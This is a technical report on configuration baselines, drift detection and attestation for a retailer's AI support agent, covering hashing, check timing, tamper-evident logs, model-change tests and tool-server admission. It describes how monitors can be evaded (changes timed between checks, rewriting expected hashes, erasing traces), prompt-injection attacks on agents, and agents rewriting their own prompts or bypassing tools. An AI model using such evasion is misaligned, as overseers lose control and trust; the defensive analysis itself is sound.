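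The retailer should therefore leave secret values out and record where each secret comes from, which account it belongs to and what it permits. Recording only a name such as "ticket-key" would not be enough, because someone could store a more powerful key under the same name. OpenClaw similarly records the source of each secret but never its value. GitHub warns that even secret names and server addresses can reveal how a system is built, and that anyone who can read the repository can see them.

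Hashing each component of the configuration separately makes the contents easier to guess, because each hash covers less unknown data. A component whose only unknown is whether debug mode is on has just two possible hashes. An outsider could also test whether a particular company's server is on the retailer's allowlist.

To prevent this, the retailer can add a separate long random value, called a salt, to each component before hashing. The salts have to stay secret, because anyone who knows a salt can include it in every guess. Salts in password databases are often public, but their main purpose there is to stop attackers from reusing precomputed tables. The retailer keeps the same salts for as long as the baseline is in use so that later hashes match. It gives the ticket company only the salt for the network policy.

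### Signing and storing the baseline

The signer should have the authority to approve the configuration and should not be the engineer who wrote the change. The signer also needs to read the configuration text, since nobody can judge a configuration from a hash of 64 hexadecimal characters. In practice, the signer reviews the differences from the previous baseline and computes the root hash on a separate machine. If the deployment software supplied the hash instead, the signature would prove very little about what the signer had approved.

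A bare hash also leaves out its context. Someone could take the signed hash of a test system and present it as the baseline for the live one. The retailer should instead sign a short record that contains:

- the name of the system and whether it is live or a test
- the root hash, the component hashes and their order
- the hash function and the version of the canonicalisation rules
- a baseline number, the approver's name and the date of approval

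An old baseline record still has a valid signature, so a checker has to accept only the latest baseline number to prevent the old record from being reused. The approval date is in the signed record, not in the configuration data, so reapproving an unchanged configuration doesn't change the root hash.

RFC 8785 includes a method for signing a record of this kind. The signer puts the record in canonical form, signs it and adds the signature as an extra field. To verify the record, a checker removes that field, puts the rest in canonical form again and tests the signature against the result.

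Where the hash is stored matters as much as whether it is signed. GitHub keeps its own unsigned hash in a compiled file beside the workflow. It acknowledges that anyone with write access can edit the workflow, recompile it and commit both files, and the hashes will still match. GitHub therefore uses the hash to catch accidental changes and relies on code review to guard against deliberate ones.

The retailer should keep the signed record in an account that a different administrator controls. The agent should have no credentials for that account, and the deployment software should have read-only access. The public key for checking signatures needs the same protection, because an attacker who replaced it could sign a new baseline. The retailer should also store the canonical text, because the hash alone would let it detect a change but not reconstruct what it approved.

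### What the KYA and OpenClaw hashes cover

KYA's hash covers an agent's stated definition. Quadri counts 18 fields, although the printed list has 19. They include the system prompt, model, permitted and forbidden tools, access level, required user roles, human oversight mode and the other agents to which the agent may delegate. KYA leaves out counters, timestamps and deployment metadata, converts the rest to the canonical JSON format defined in RFC 8785 and hashes the result with SHA-256.

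Quadri claims that two definitions with the same meaning always give the same hash. That is doubtful for lists, because RFC 8785 preserves their order. If an engineer reorders the tools, the hash will change unless KYA sorts them first, and the published algorithm doesn't include sorting. The algorithm also has no step for resolving parent definitions. The hashed field "extends" refers to another definition, so a change to that parent could leave the child's hash unchanged.

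OpenClaw separates its rules from the settings that it checks against them. OpenClaw's *Accept and watch policy state* describes four hashes:

- The policy hash identifies the file of rules, such as "Telegram must not be enabled".
- The workspace hash identifies the settings that OpenClaw observed when it checked those rules.
- The findings hash identifies the list of violations.
- The attestation hash combines the other three with a marker for whether the check was clean.

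The attestation hash excludes the time of the check, so two checks of the same state give the same value. If an operator changes a model setting but no rule, the attestation hash will typically change while the policy hash stays the same. The operator can therefore compare the two hashes to decide whether to look at the rules or at the system.

What the attestation hash covers depends partly on which rules the operator has written. For example, turning on rules about an agent's file access adds those settings to the workspace hash. Two organisations that both report a clean attestation hash may therefore have checked quite different things, so a reviewer should ask for the rule file. OpenClaw's *Policy* also states that the feature does not enforce anything when the agent calls a tool.

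| | KYA | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Included in full | Not among the listed checks |
| Model and tools | Included | Model choice and declared tool details |
| Network | A flag for outbound access, but no destinations | Access to private networks and exposure of the gateway |
| Container image | Not included | Not among the listed checks |
| Credentials | No field for them | Source and type, but not values or each agent's credential store |
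| Signature | The operator can sign the approved hash | None described |

Neither product hashes the retailer's egress allowlist. If an engineer added analytics.example to the proxy's list, KYA's hash would change only if the hostname also appeared in a hashed field, such as a tool's definition. OpenClaw's hashes would stay the same, because the list belongs to the proxy, not OpenClaw. The retailer could use either product to hash the agent's own settings, but it would have to hash the network policy and container image separately and combine all the hashes under its own root hash.

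OpenClaw's use of the word "attestation" could mislead a customer, because the program computes the attestation hash itself from settings that it reads, and no independent component signs the result. OpenClaw's *Run and configure policy checks* shows the expected hashes stored in OpenClaw's own configuration file. Someone who can edit that file could loosen a setting, run the check again and save the new hash as the expected one.

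KYA's signature is stronger evidence because an auditor can use the operator's public key to confirm that the operator approved a particular definition. But the signature comes from the operator, not from separate hardware that measured the running agent, so the auditor still cannot tell which definition the agent is using.

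## Checking for configuration changes during a deployment period

To find out whether the agent still runs under the signed baseline, the retailer has to read the settings from the running system and compare them with the baseline. It has to repeat this throughout the deployment period, the time for which it makes a claim about the agent.

### The comparison loop

A small program, the checker, does the comparison from a machine that neither the agent nor its engineers can alter. Each run has five steps:

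1. Read the loaded configuration. The checker gets the rules from the firewalls and the proxy, the image hash from the software that runs the containers, and the prompt and tools from the agent program.
2. Write these settings in the same canonical form as the baseline and hash them.
3. Check the signature on the latest baseline record and compare the root hashes.
4. Log the result, including the time and the baseline number.
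5. If the hashes differ, find the component that changed and pass the case to someone who can classify it.

The checker should log matches as well as mismatches. A log that contained only mismatches would look the same whether the configuration hadn't changed all month or the checker had crashed on the second day. Some services don't let a customer read back the full settings, as with Vercel's firewall policies. For those, the retailer can instead repeat the forbidden requests from its egress tests.

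A mismatch can have three explanations:

- **Approved change.** An authorised person has signed a new baseline with this hash, but the checker is still using the old one.
- **Error.** An approved process went wrong. For example, a deployment may have loaded last month's policy on one machine, or an upgrade may have changed how the checker reads a file.
- **Unauthorised change.** Someone or something changed a setting without approval. This includes an engineer's well-meant edit as well as an edit by an intruder or by the agent.

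The retailer should treat a mismatch as unauthorised until someone explains it, and whoever made a change should not classify it. Many mismatches have mundane causes. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* lists a manual tweak in one environment, an experimental override that nobody reverted, and a guardrail (a safety filter) that someone changed during an incident.

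Quadri illustrates the loop with a 28-day history of one agent under KYA, which is an example rather than a trial. The hash stays constant for 17 days. On day 18 someone edits the system prompt without a review, the hash changes, and KYA alerts the operator. Quadri's tests show that KYA's drift detection runs on four kinds of database, but they don't measure how quickly or reliably it finds changes.

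### When to run the check

| Timing | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At start-up | A wrong image, prompt or policy at deployment | Every later change, and an agent may run for weeks |
| At each task | A change still in force when the next case arrives | A change that begins and ends between tasks, or during one |
| On a change event | An edit within seconds, often with the editor's name | An edit by a route that produces no event |
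| At intervals | A lasting change, whatever its route | A change that ends before the next check |

Checking the configuration at each task can stop the agent before it handles a customer's case under the wrong settings. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose this for system prompts in financial firms. Their design compares the prompt's hash with the registered one every time the agent runs, and a mismatch raises an alert and suspends the agent. It also scans the agents' configuration files on a schedule and whenever someone saves a new version.

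AWS likewise combines change events with scheduled comparisons. It recommends comparing the development, staging and production environments, which can reveal differences that built up over months. This is especially useful for the retailer because it ran its egress tests in a disposable sandbox. If the live policy now differs from the sandbox policy, the test results no longer apply.

### What checks at fixed intervals miss

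Suppose the checker runs every T minutes, and someone changes a setting at a random moment and restores it d minutes later. If d is at least T, a check will always detect the change. If d is shorter, a check will detect it only if the change starts in the last d minutes before that check, so the probability of detection is d/T. With hourly checks, a ten-minute change has a 10/60, or one in six, chance of being detected.

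A change that nobody reverses remains until the next check. The wait can be anything from zero to T, and the average is T/2.

| Time between checks | Chance of finding a one-minute change | Chance of finding a ten-minute change | Average wait for a lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20% | 100% | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1.7% | 16.7% | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 0.07% | 0.7% | 12 hours |

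Repeated changes are easier to find. If someone makes a change that lasts ten minutes once a day at random times, hourly checks have about a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one within a week (1 − (5/6)^7).

A single short change can still do great damage. If someone removed the daily limit on data sent to the ticket system and the connection carried 10 MB a second, all 100 MB of customer records could leave in ten seconds instead of 20 days. An hourly check would find a ten-second change only one time in 360. Interval checks therefore work much better for mistakes, which usually last until someone notices them, than for brief, deliberate changes.

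The retailer also has to count the time between a check and someone reading its result. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) separates this delay from the wait for the next check. In its design, small embedded devices measure their own memory on a schedule and keep the records until a verifier collects them. The newest record is on average half a measuring interval old at collection. If the retailer's checker ran every five minutes but staff read its log only once each morning, a lasting change could go unnoticed for almost a day.

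### Randomly timed checks

The d/T formula assumes that the change starts at a random moment. Someone who knows that the checker runs on the hour can change a setting at 10:01 and restore it at 10:59, and every check will match.

The retailer can prevent this by making checks equally likely at every moment. In each short slice of time s, the chance of a check is s/T, where T is now the average gap between checks. A change that lasts for time d covers d/s slices, so the chance that no check finds it is (1 − s/T)^(d/s). As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−d/T), so the probability of finding the change is 1 − exp(−d/T).

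| Length of change | Hourly checks, change at a random time | Hourly checks, change timed to avoid them | Random checks, one an hour on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16.7% | 0% | 15.4% |
| 50 minutes | 83.3% | 0% | 56.5% |
| 2 hours | 100% | 100% | 86.5% |

Random checks are slightly worse than hourly ones at finding an accidental ten-minute change and much worse at finding a long one. The average time to detect a lasting change also doubles, from T/2 to T, because the gaps between random checks vary and a change is more likely to start in a long one. But an intruder gains nothing by choosing when to start a change. The retailer can run both kinds, using hourly checks to limit how long a mistake can go undetected and random checks to make it risky to time a change to fall between checks.

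One check at a random minute of each clock hour would be a weaker substitute, because an intruder who noticed a check at 10:05 would know that the next could not come before 11:00. Carpent and colleagues use regular intervals in their analysis, but suggest that irregular ones could help against malware that enters a device and then leaves.

Random timing does not help if an intruder can see a check coming. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, point out that malware on a device can erase itself when it sees the verifier's request. The retailer's checker should therefore read the firewalls and the proxy directly, from outside the sandbox, wherever it can. Asking the agent's own machine for its settings would give an intruder there a chance to restore them first.

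### Equal hashes at the start and end

Suppose the checker finds HASH-A on 1 November and again on 30 November, but an engineer added analytics.example to the allowlist on 9 November and removed it on 11 November. Both hashes are correct, yet the agent could reach an unapproved destination for two days. A hash identifies the settings at one moment and contains no information about earlier ones.

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon describe the same problem in sensors that measure a city's energy use. Someone could change the sensors' software to report false readings, then reinstall the expected software just before each scheduled check. The researchers' remedy, RATA, adds a small piece of hardware that monitors every write to the device's program memory. It stores the time of the latest write where the device's software cannot alter it, and the device includes that time in its authenticated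 answer.

If the latest write happened before the deployment period began, the program stayed the same throughout the period. If it happened later, the verifier knows something rewrote the memory at least once, but has to find out what did. RATA detects changes without blocking them, so the device's owner can still install legitimate updates.

RATA works on simple chips with about 64 kilobytes of memory. The retailer's configuration is spread across a proxy, two firewalls, a Kubernetes cluster and several other places, and no single component monitors every write to all of them. Kubernetes offers something similar for each policy, a version number that changes whenever someone writes to it. If the number is the same on 1 and 30 November, nobody edited that policy, but someone could still have added a second policy and deleted it.

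### A log of change events

The retailer can log changes to the rest of the configuration. Each entry records the time, the person or program responsible, the component, its hash before and after the change, and the approval. AWS CloudTrail records changes to AWS settings. AWS notes that infrastructure management tools often don't cover prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions, and recommends keeping these in a separate versioned store that sends notifications when someone changes them.

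Interval checks can test whether the log is complete. For each component, the "before" hash in an entry should equal the "after" hash in the previous one, and the hash that the checker computes should equal the latest "after" hash. If either comparison fails, something changed without producing an event, as could happen if an engineer edited a rule by hand on the machine. Neither method detects a change that produces no event and is reversed before the next check.

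The times in the log need checking too. Quadri's KYA stores two times with each version of an agent's definition: when the change happened, according to the system that reported it, and when the database received the report. A large difference between the two can mean a slow connection, a wrong clock or a backdated entry.

An intruder may try to edit the log to hide a change. An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits or deletions, and a hash chain makes it possible to detect a violation of that rule. Each entry gets a value computed from its own contents and the previous value:

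c_n = H(c_(n−1) || e_n)

Here e_n is entry number n and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 40, its value changes, and so does every value after it.

Chaining the log entries helps only if someone else holds a value from later in the chain. An intruder who controls the whole log can alter entry 40 and recompute the rest, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The retailer can send the newest value every hour to an account with a different administrator. If anyone then rewrites an entry from before the last transfer, the chain will no longer match the stored value.

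KYA's chain uses a keyed hash, which only someone with a secret key can compute. The operator holds the key and could recompute the chain, although Quadri claims at one point that not even the operator can rewrite the record. Elsewhere, Quadri acknowledges this limit and says that customers who need stronger evidence publish the newest chain value to a separate log.

The arrangement works only if every route for changing the configuration produces an event and the logging software keeps running. The entries must also be true when the software writes them, because the chain protects false entries as well as true ones.

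The measured system must not be able to reset the checker's clock. Carpent and colleagues describe malware that is present during a scheduled measurement, deletes the record of it, sets the clock back and leaves. The device then takes a clean measurement for the same time slot, and the malware can return and correct the clock. If malware cannot reset the clock, it can still delete a record but cannot forge a replacement, so the deletion leaves a visible gap in the schedule. Random checks have no expected times, so the retailer should number the results to make a deletion visible.

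### An approved change in the middle of the period

The retailer may have good reasons to change the configuration during a deployment period. Suppose the period is November 2026. On 16 November the engineers build the agent's libraries into the container image and delete the package mirror from the allowlist, which changes the root hash. An authorised person signs baseline 2 at 11:00, and the agent's two machines load it at 14:00 and 14:06.

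| Interval | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November, 00:00, to 16 November, 14:00 | Baseline 1 | Baseline 1 |
| 16 November, 14:00 to 14:06 | Baseline 2 | Baseline 1 |
| 16 November, 14:06, to the end of 30 November | Baseline 2 | Baseline 2 |

On each machine, the approved change ends one configuration interval and starts another when the machine loads the new settings, which can be hours after the approval. If machine A had produced no change event and the checker ran at half past each hour, the retailer would know only that the switch happened between 13:30 and 14:30. The retailer can claim that the agent ran under approved configurations all month and say when each was in force, but not that the configuration stayed the same.

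During the switch the checker has to accept both baselines, so the retailer should set a time limit on this, such as 30 minutes. After that, a return to baseline 1 counts as drift, because an intruder could otherwise restore the agent's access to the mirror by reloading the old policy. If the new image fails, an authorised person can restore the old one by signing baseline 3 with the same root hash as baseline 1. KYA handles rollbacks similarly, adding a new version that copies the old definition and leaving the history intact.

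When the retailer's scheduled job removes an expired entry from the allowlist, the network policy changes and the checker will report a mismatch. The retailer can avoid this alarm by signing the next baseline in advance and giving it a start date.

### Alerting, reversing or suspending

An alert leaves the decision to a person, so it cannot break anything, but the response can be slow. If the checker finds a change at 02:00 and nobody reads the alert until 08:00, the change stays in force for another six hours. Automatic reversal restores the baseline within seconds, and suspension stops the agent from taking new cases until someone has investigated.

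Automatic reversal can cause serious harm when the change is an emergency fix. Suppose hostile text in a message makes the agent copy customers' addresses into other people's tickets, and the on-call engineer stops the leak by removing the agent's permission to post replies. The approved configuration includes that permission, so reversal would restart the leak. Reversal can also undo a fix that widens access. If the ticket company moves to a backup server and the engineer adds its hostname to the allowlist, reversal would cut the agent off again.

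AWS recommends automated remediation for unauthorised or unintended changes. However, one of its examples of drift is a guardrail that someone changed during an incident, and a hash comparison cannot show whether that change caused the incident or stopped it. An engineer responding to an incident therefore needs a fast way to get a change approved, such as a temporary baseline that a second person signs and that expires after 24 hours unless the usual reviewers confirm it.

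The software should save the changed settings before reversing any change, because restoring the baseline overwrites evidence. Reversing a change also leaves an intruder's credentials intact, so the intruder can make the change again.

Suspending an agent is safer when nobody knows what has happened, but it stops the service and lets anyone who can make a trivial edit take the agent offline. It can also stop other agents that depend on the suspended one. In a simulation of 17 agents by Narayanan and Nagaraj, the failure of one agent blocked six others that relied on it directly or indirectly.

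Narayanan and Nagaraj suspend an agent whenever its prompt does not match its hash, but respond more gradually to shifts in its written reasoning. A small shift leads to human review, while a large or unresolved one leads to quarantine. This makes sense because a statistical measure of reasoning will sometimes raise false alarms, whereas a hash comparison is exact. They tested the gradual response only on synthetic data, and their simulation did not include the prompt check.

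A mismatched hash has no size, but the component hashes and the saved text show which setting changed and in which direction. The retailer can use this to choose its first response:

| Change | First response |
|---|---|
| A new destination or a looser limit, with no emergency approval | Save the evidence, reverse the change and alert the on-call engineer |
| A removed destination, permission or tool | Leave it in place and alert the on-call engineer |
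| A different system prompt | Take no new cases until someone has read the differences |
| A different container image | Suspend the agent and investigate |

### Checking actions as well as settings

An agent can cause harm while its settings match the baseline. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and send email. Each action is harmless alone, but together they can leak data. The paper adds that an agent able to run code might rewrite its own prompt, or write a function that sends email directly, bypassing the controlled email tool.

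In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested AEGIS, a system that checks the actions of AI agents on shared supercomputers. A component in each machine's operating-system kernel records the files an agent opens, the programs it starts, its network connections and the amount of data it sends. Every second, AEGIS signs this record together with a hash of the agent's running process and sends both to a central verifier. The verifier compares them with rules for the agent's task. It also sends random challenges, so that a machine cannot delay its report, and keeps its decisions in a hash-chained log.

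AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that the researchers tried, each in all three trials. Two attacks hid instructions where the agent would read them, one in a shared data file and the other in a temporary folder that other users could write to. The third used a compromised tool. In the fourth, one agent left data in a shared location and a second agent sent it out.

| Reporting interval | Median delay before detection | Verifier's processor use |
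|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 50.2 milliseconds | 0.439% |
| 1 second | 500.2 milliseconds | 0.039% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% |

The delays are half the interval because the researchers started each attack halfway through one. A lasting change made at a random moment would have the same average delay, T/2, but individual delays would range from almost zero to the full interval. The test's design therefore explains why the four attacks had such similar median delays at the one-second setting, from 500.13 to 500.27 milliseconds.

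Unlike a settings check, AEGIS records actions throughout the interval between reports, so a connection that opens and closes between two reports still appears in the next one. A shorter interval therefore reduces the delay before detection but has little effect on whether AEGIS finds the action. However, AEGIS does not block the action. In the trials, the attacks sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before detection. That is very little data, but the upper end is enough for one of the retailer's customer records, which is 500 bytes.

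Three trials of each attack is a small number, because a detector that worked half the time would pass all three one time in eight. Since AEGIS applies fixed rules, testing a wider variety of attacks would be more informative than repeating the same ones. In a separate controlled test, when Li and colleagues removed any one of four specialised checks, one of the four attacks went undetected. They also ran six harmless workflows with 42 actions and got no false alarms. If those actions were independent, that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 per cent.

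Depending on the severity of the violation, AEGIS can slow the agent down, withdraw its access to shared files, pause its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials. AEGIS treats anything its rules permit as compliant, so people have to write those rules correctly. Li and colleagues also assume that the kernel, the recording component and the job scheduler are trustworthy. An intruder with full control of the machine could falsify the record before AEGIS signs it.

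## Finding changes that leave the configuration hash unchanged

The retailer's baseline contains a hash of the container image, which changes whenever the image does. For the model, the baseline contains only a name, because the model runs on another company's servers. If that company serves a different model under the same name, the component hash is still MODEL-1 and the checker reports a match. Quadri acknowledges the same gap in KYA, whose hash does not detect changes to a provider's model, the data a tool returns or the documents an agent searches.

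### Five things the configuration only names

| What the configuration names | What the retailer can pin | What it can only observe | Who holds the missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model alias | A dated version, if the provider offers one | The model's answers | The model company |
| A remote tool | Its name, description and inputs | What it does when the agent calls it | The company that runs the tool |
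| A hostname | The server's cryptographic key or its address | Where the name leads at each connection | The site's owner and its hosting provider |
| A feature flag | The value, if the software lets the retailer set it | A change in how the service behaves | Whoever operates the flag |
| A document collection | A hash of each document, if the retailer keeps the collection | The passages that the agent receives from someone else's collection | The collection's owner |

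A model alias is a name that the provider points at whichever version it currently recommends. Choosing a dated version avoids these planned updates, but the retailer still has to trust the provider to keep serving that version. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer's configuration file would have contained the old name before and after the redirect. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected the change with their own test and confirmed it using Together AI's changelog.

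Sometimes the provider doesn't know that the system has changed either. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

A hostname can also start pointing to a different service. If the ticket company sells its product, the buyer can move tickets.example to its own servers and obtain a valid certificate, so the agent will connect as before. The retailer's proxy could accept only the current server's key, but that would also block the ticket system after a routine key replacement. A less disruptive option is for the retailer to log the address and certificate at each connection and ask the ticket company about any change it doesn't recognise.

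A feature flag is a setting that a program fetches from a server while it runs, which lets the program's maker turn on a function without releasing a new version. If the flag server isn't on the egress allowlist, the agent's program can't fetch new values and will usually fall back on the defaults in its container image, which the baseline covers. The retailer can't control flags inside the ticket system or the model service this way. Vendors often turn on a new function for a few customers first, so a test account may not show what the live account does.

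The retailer's returns policy is a small document collection, so the retailer can hash the approved text and have the checker compare that hash with a hash of the text the agent receives. For a larger collection, it can combine the document hashes into a root hash, as it does for the configuration. It should also record the version of the search software, because an update could change which passages the agent sees even if every document stays the same. Customers' tickets change all the time, so the retailer can only log which ones the agent read.

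### Statistical tests of a model endpoint

A customer can check whether a model has changed by sending it the same prompts at intervals and comparing how often each answer appears. Comparing hashes of the answers would not work, because an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently. Models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but even at temperature zero, other requests on the same server can slightly alter the calculation.

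Chauvin and colleagues designed such a test, called B3IT, for customers who can see only the model's output. It relies on prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the model gives the same first token every time. The test has four steps:

1. Send many very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that produce more than one first token.
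2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and record the first tokens. These 250 answers are the baseline.
3. At each later check, send each prompt three times, which gives 15 answers.
4. Measure how far the later frequencies are from the baseline for each prompt, and average the five results.

The measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in frequency:

TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

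Here p_i is the share of token i in the baseline and q_i is its share in the later answers. Suppose the baseline for one prompt has 25 answers starting with "Yes" and 25 with "No". If the three later answers all start with "Yes", the distance is ½ (|0.5 − 1| + |0.5 − 0|) = 0.5. If two start with "Yes" and one with "No", it is about 0.17.

Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence, because an unchanged model with an even tie gives the same token three times in a row with probability 2 × (½)^3, or 25 per cent. The paper's formula gives the same false-alarm rate for a simpler version of the test, which raises an alarm whenever a token appears in only one of the two sets of answers. With ten later answers instead of three, the rate falls to 0.2 per cent. If a change breaks the tie, the test almost always detects it in both cases, because the 50 baseline answers almost certainly include the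 token that has disappeared. The test cannot detect a change that leaves the tie intact.

Using several prompts also reduces false alarms. If the retailer raised an alarm only when each of the five prompts gave a single token, the false-alarm rate would be 0.25^5, or about 0.1 per cent, provided the ties were even and the answers independent. Hourly checks would still produce about 0.7 false alarms in a 30-day month, so the retailer should repeat the test before acting on an alarm. This rule would also miss a change that broke only some of the ties.

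Chauvin and colleagues tried the five-prompt test, B3IT, on nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They altered copies of each model by training it further, removing some of its weights or adding random noise. The test's ROC AUC was 0.9, which means it would score a comparison with a changed model higher than one with an unchanged model 90 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the next-best method that used only the model's output scored 0.61 at a similar cost. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change was a single step of further training. These scores average over every possible alarm threshold, so the retailer can't use them to predict the false-alarm rate at the threshold it chooses.

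The open-source tool *servseal* comes with explicit rates for changes to how a provider selects tokens. Its author simulated two such changes on GPT-2, a small, older model: discarding the least likely tokens and raising the temperature by 5 per cent.

| Sampled tokens per test | False alarms | Detects discarded tokens | Detects the higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 4% | 83% | 88% |
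| 5,000 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 15,000 | 2% | 100% | 100% |

These are the author's own measurements on one model and have not been peer-reviewed. But the two tests complement each other, because B3IT runs at temperature zero and would probably miss both changes. A weekly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year.

### Unexplained changes at real providers

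Chauvin and colleagues ran B3IT once a day for 23 days on 53 commercial endpoints and found lasting changes at eight of them. The Together AI redirection directly explains one of the eight.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) is a longer study that used log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with public weights, which a customer might expect to be the most stable. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers used a strict criterion for counting a change, but they had no independent record of what the providers had done.

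When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. The test cannot show what changed, because new weights, a different system prompt and new server software can all shift the same probabilities. After an alarm, the retailer should rerun its own test cases to see whether the agent still handles tickets properly. It can also require the model company to explain changes as part of their contract.

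Neither method works on every endpoint. B3IT found suitable prompts on 78 per cent of 131 endpoints, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints reachable through the gateway OpenRouter returned log probabilities, which the other method needs. Both methods use only the start of an answer, so they could miss a change that shortened answers. They would also be poor at detecting a fault like Anthropic's. If 16 per cent of requests went to faulty servers at random, only two or three of B3IT's 15 later answers would come from those servers.

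A dishonest provider could recognise test prompts such as a single "x", which look nothing like a customer's question about a parcel, and send them to the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, but the tester needs full access to a reference copy of the model, which the retailer cannot get if the weights are secret. Attestation of the weights the provider has loaded would be more direct evidence.

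### Tool servers before and after admission

Suppose the ticket company offers its functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent's program list a server's tools and call them. MCP has no step for deciding whether to trust the server or which of its tools to use. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes such a step, based on a product from Metere's company, Enclawed.

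The server publishes a signed document with its identity, publisher, version and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before using the server, the agent's program checks that:

1. the document is well formed and describes a tool server
2. it has a signature and names the signing key
3. the key is on the operator's own list of trusted keys and has not expired
4. the operator lets that key vouch for this class of data
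5. the signature is valid
6. the class is high enough for the data the agent will send
7. the server's hostname is on the document's list, if it has one

If any check fails, a strictly configured program refuses the server. Enclawed's open version only warns the operator and lets them continue, so a reviewer should ask which version is running. Public servers do not yet publish these documents. For example, Enclawed admits Google's Gmail server based on a file that Enclawed itself signed.

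Even after admitting a server, the program allows only the tools on the operator's separate list for that server, and refuses any other tool before it sends anything. Metere had a language model invent 27,025 different disguised tool names, and the program refused them all, as expected, because it accepts only exact matches. Metere's other tests were more informative, because they exposed a flaw in an earlier version that let a server on one host present a document meant for another.

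The server can still change after admission. For example, the ticket company's "post reply" tool might start accepting a list of extra recipients and emailing each one a copy. The program repeats the admission check before every call, but the call still goes through because the server's identity, its signature and the tool's name have not changed. An attacker who runs a server could deliberately show a harmless description at first and change it later.

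Metere leaves these changes to a separate monitor, which the paper describes but does not test. After admission, the monitor saves the first description it receives for each tool under the server's identity and the tool's name, then compares later descriptions with it. The admission check keeps an impostor's tools from becoming the baseline. The retailer should instead compare descriptions with those in its signed baseline, because the monitor would miss a change made between approval and the first connection.

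Even this monitor checks only what the server publishes about its tools. If "post reply" began sending extra copies with no change to its description, the retailer would have to detect the change by its effect. It could add a second mailbox as a follower on a test ticket, post a reply to the ticket at intervals, and check that nothing arrives in that mailbox.

### Human approval in the settings and in practice

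KYA's hash includes a field for the agent's human oversight mode, but a matching hash does not show that anyone reviewed the agent's work. KYA therefore records both the configured mode and the mode actually used each time the agent runs. Quadri gives the example of an agent set to "hybrid" that runs without human involvement 90 per cent of the time.

For the retailer, "hybrid" could mean that the agent answers routine questions alone and a person approves any reply that promises a replacement. Suppose 30 per cent of cases needed approval during testing. In November the agent handles 2,000 cases, so the retailer expects about 600 approvals.

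| Mode | Expected cases | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|
| A person approved the reply | 600 | 200 |
| The agent acted alone | 1,400 | 1,800 |

The configuration hash matched all month, yet the agent acted alone in 1,800 of 2,000 cases. At the expected rate of 30 per cent, there would have been 600 approvals, but there were only 200. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a shortfall of 400, because random variation would typically move the number of approvals by about 20 (√(2,000 × 0.3 × 0.7)). Customers may have asked for fewer replacements, or the approval screen may release a reply automatically when nobody responds within ten minutes. Someone has to read a sample of the 1,800 cases to find out.

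The gap also affects KYA's risk score, which runs from 0 to 100. KYA adds 10 points for an agent in hybrid mode and 30 for one with no human oversight, then multiplies the total for certain risky combinations of features. Some of these multipliers apply only to agents that act alone. Since KYA uses the configured mode, the score could be more than 20 points too low for an agent that is configured as hybrid but in practice works almost entirely alone.

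KYA's comparison is simplest when the configuration requires a person to approve every action, because any unapproved action is then a mismatch. For a hybrid agent, the retailer has to decide what share of actions it expects a person to approve. The comparison would show no gap if the software logged an automatic release as an approval, so the retailer should check that each recorded approval has a named person and a time in the approval system's own log.

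## Producing attestation evidence for an outside verifier

The ticket company lets the retailer's agent read customers' cases, so it may want proof that the agent runs under the approved settings. It cannot rely on the retailer's logs alone, because the retailer controls them.

### What a signed report leaves on trust

The simplest evidence is a report that the retailer writes and signs. For November it might give the root hashes of baselines 1 and 2, the time each machine switched between them, and the number of checks and mismatches. The signature shows only who signed the text, so the ticket company has to take the following on trust:

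- The checker read the settings from running machines, not from a file.
- Those machines are the ones that connect to the ticket system.
- The report includes every mismatch.
- The proxy and firewall software that applied the settings was genuine.

The report is still useful because a false written statement may breach a contract. An auditor could confirm some of these points, but only for the day of the visit. Attestation lets the ticket company rely less on the retailer and more on the processor's manufacturer.

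### The roles in RFC 9334

RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), defines standard names for the parties in an attestation exchange.

| Role | What it does | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The machine that runs the agent |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against reference values and a policy | A program at the ticket company, or an outside attestation service |
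| Relying party | Uses the verifier's result to make a decision | The ticket company, which decides whether to accept the agent's requests |
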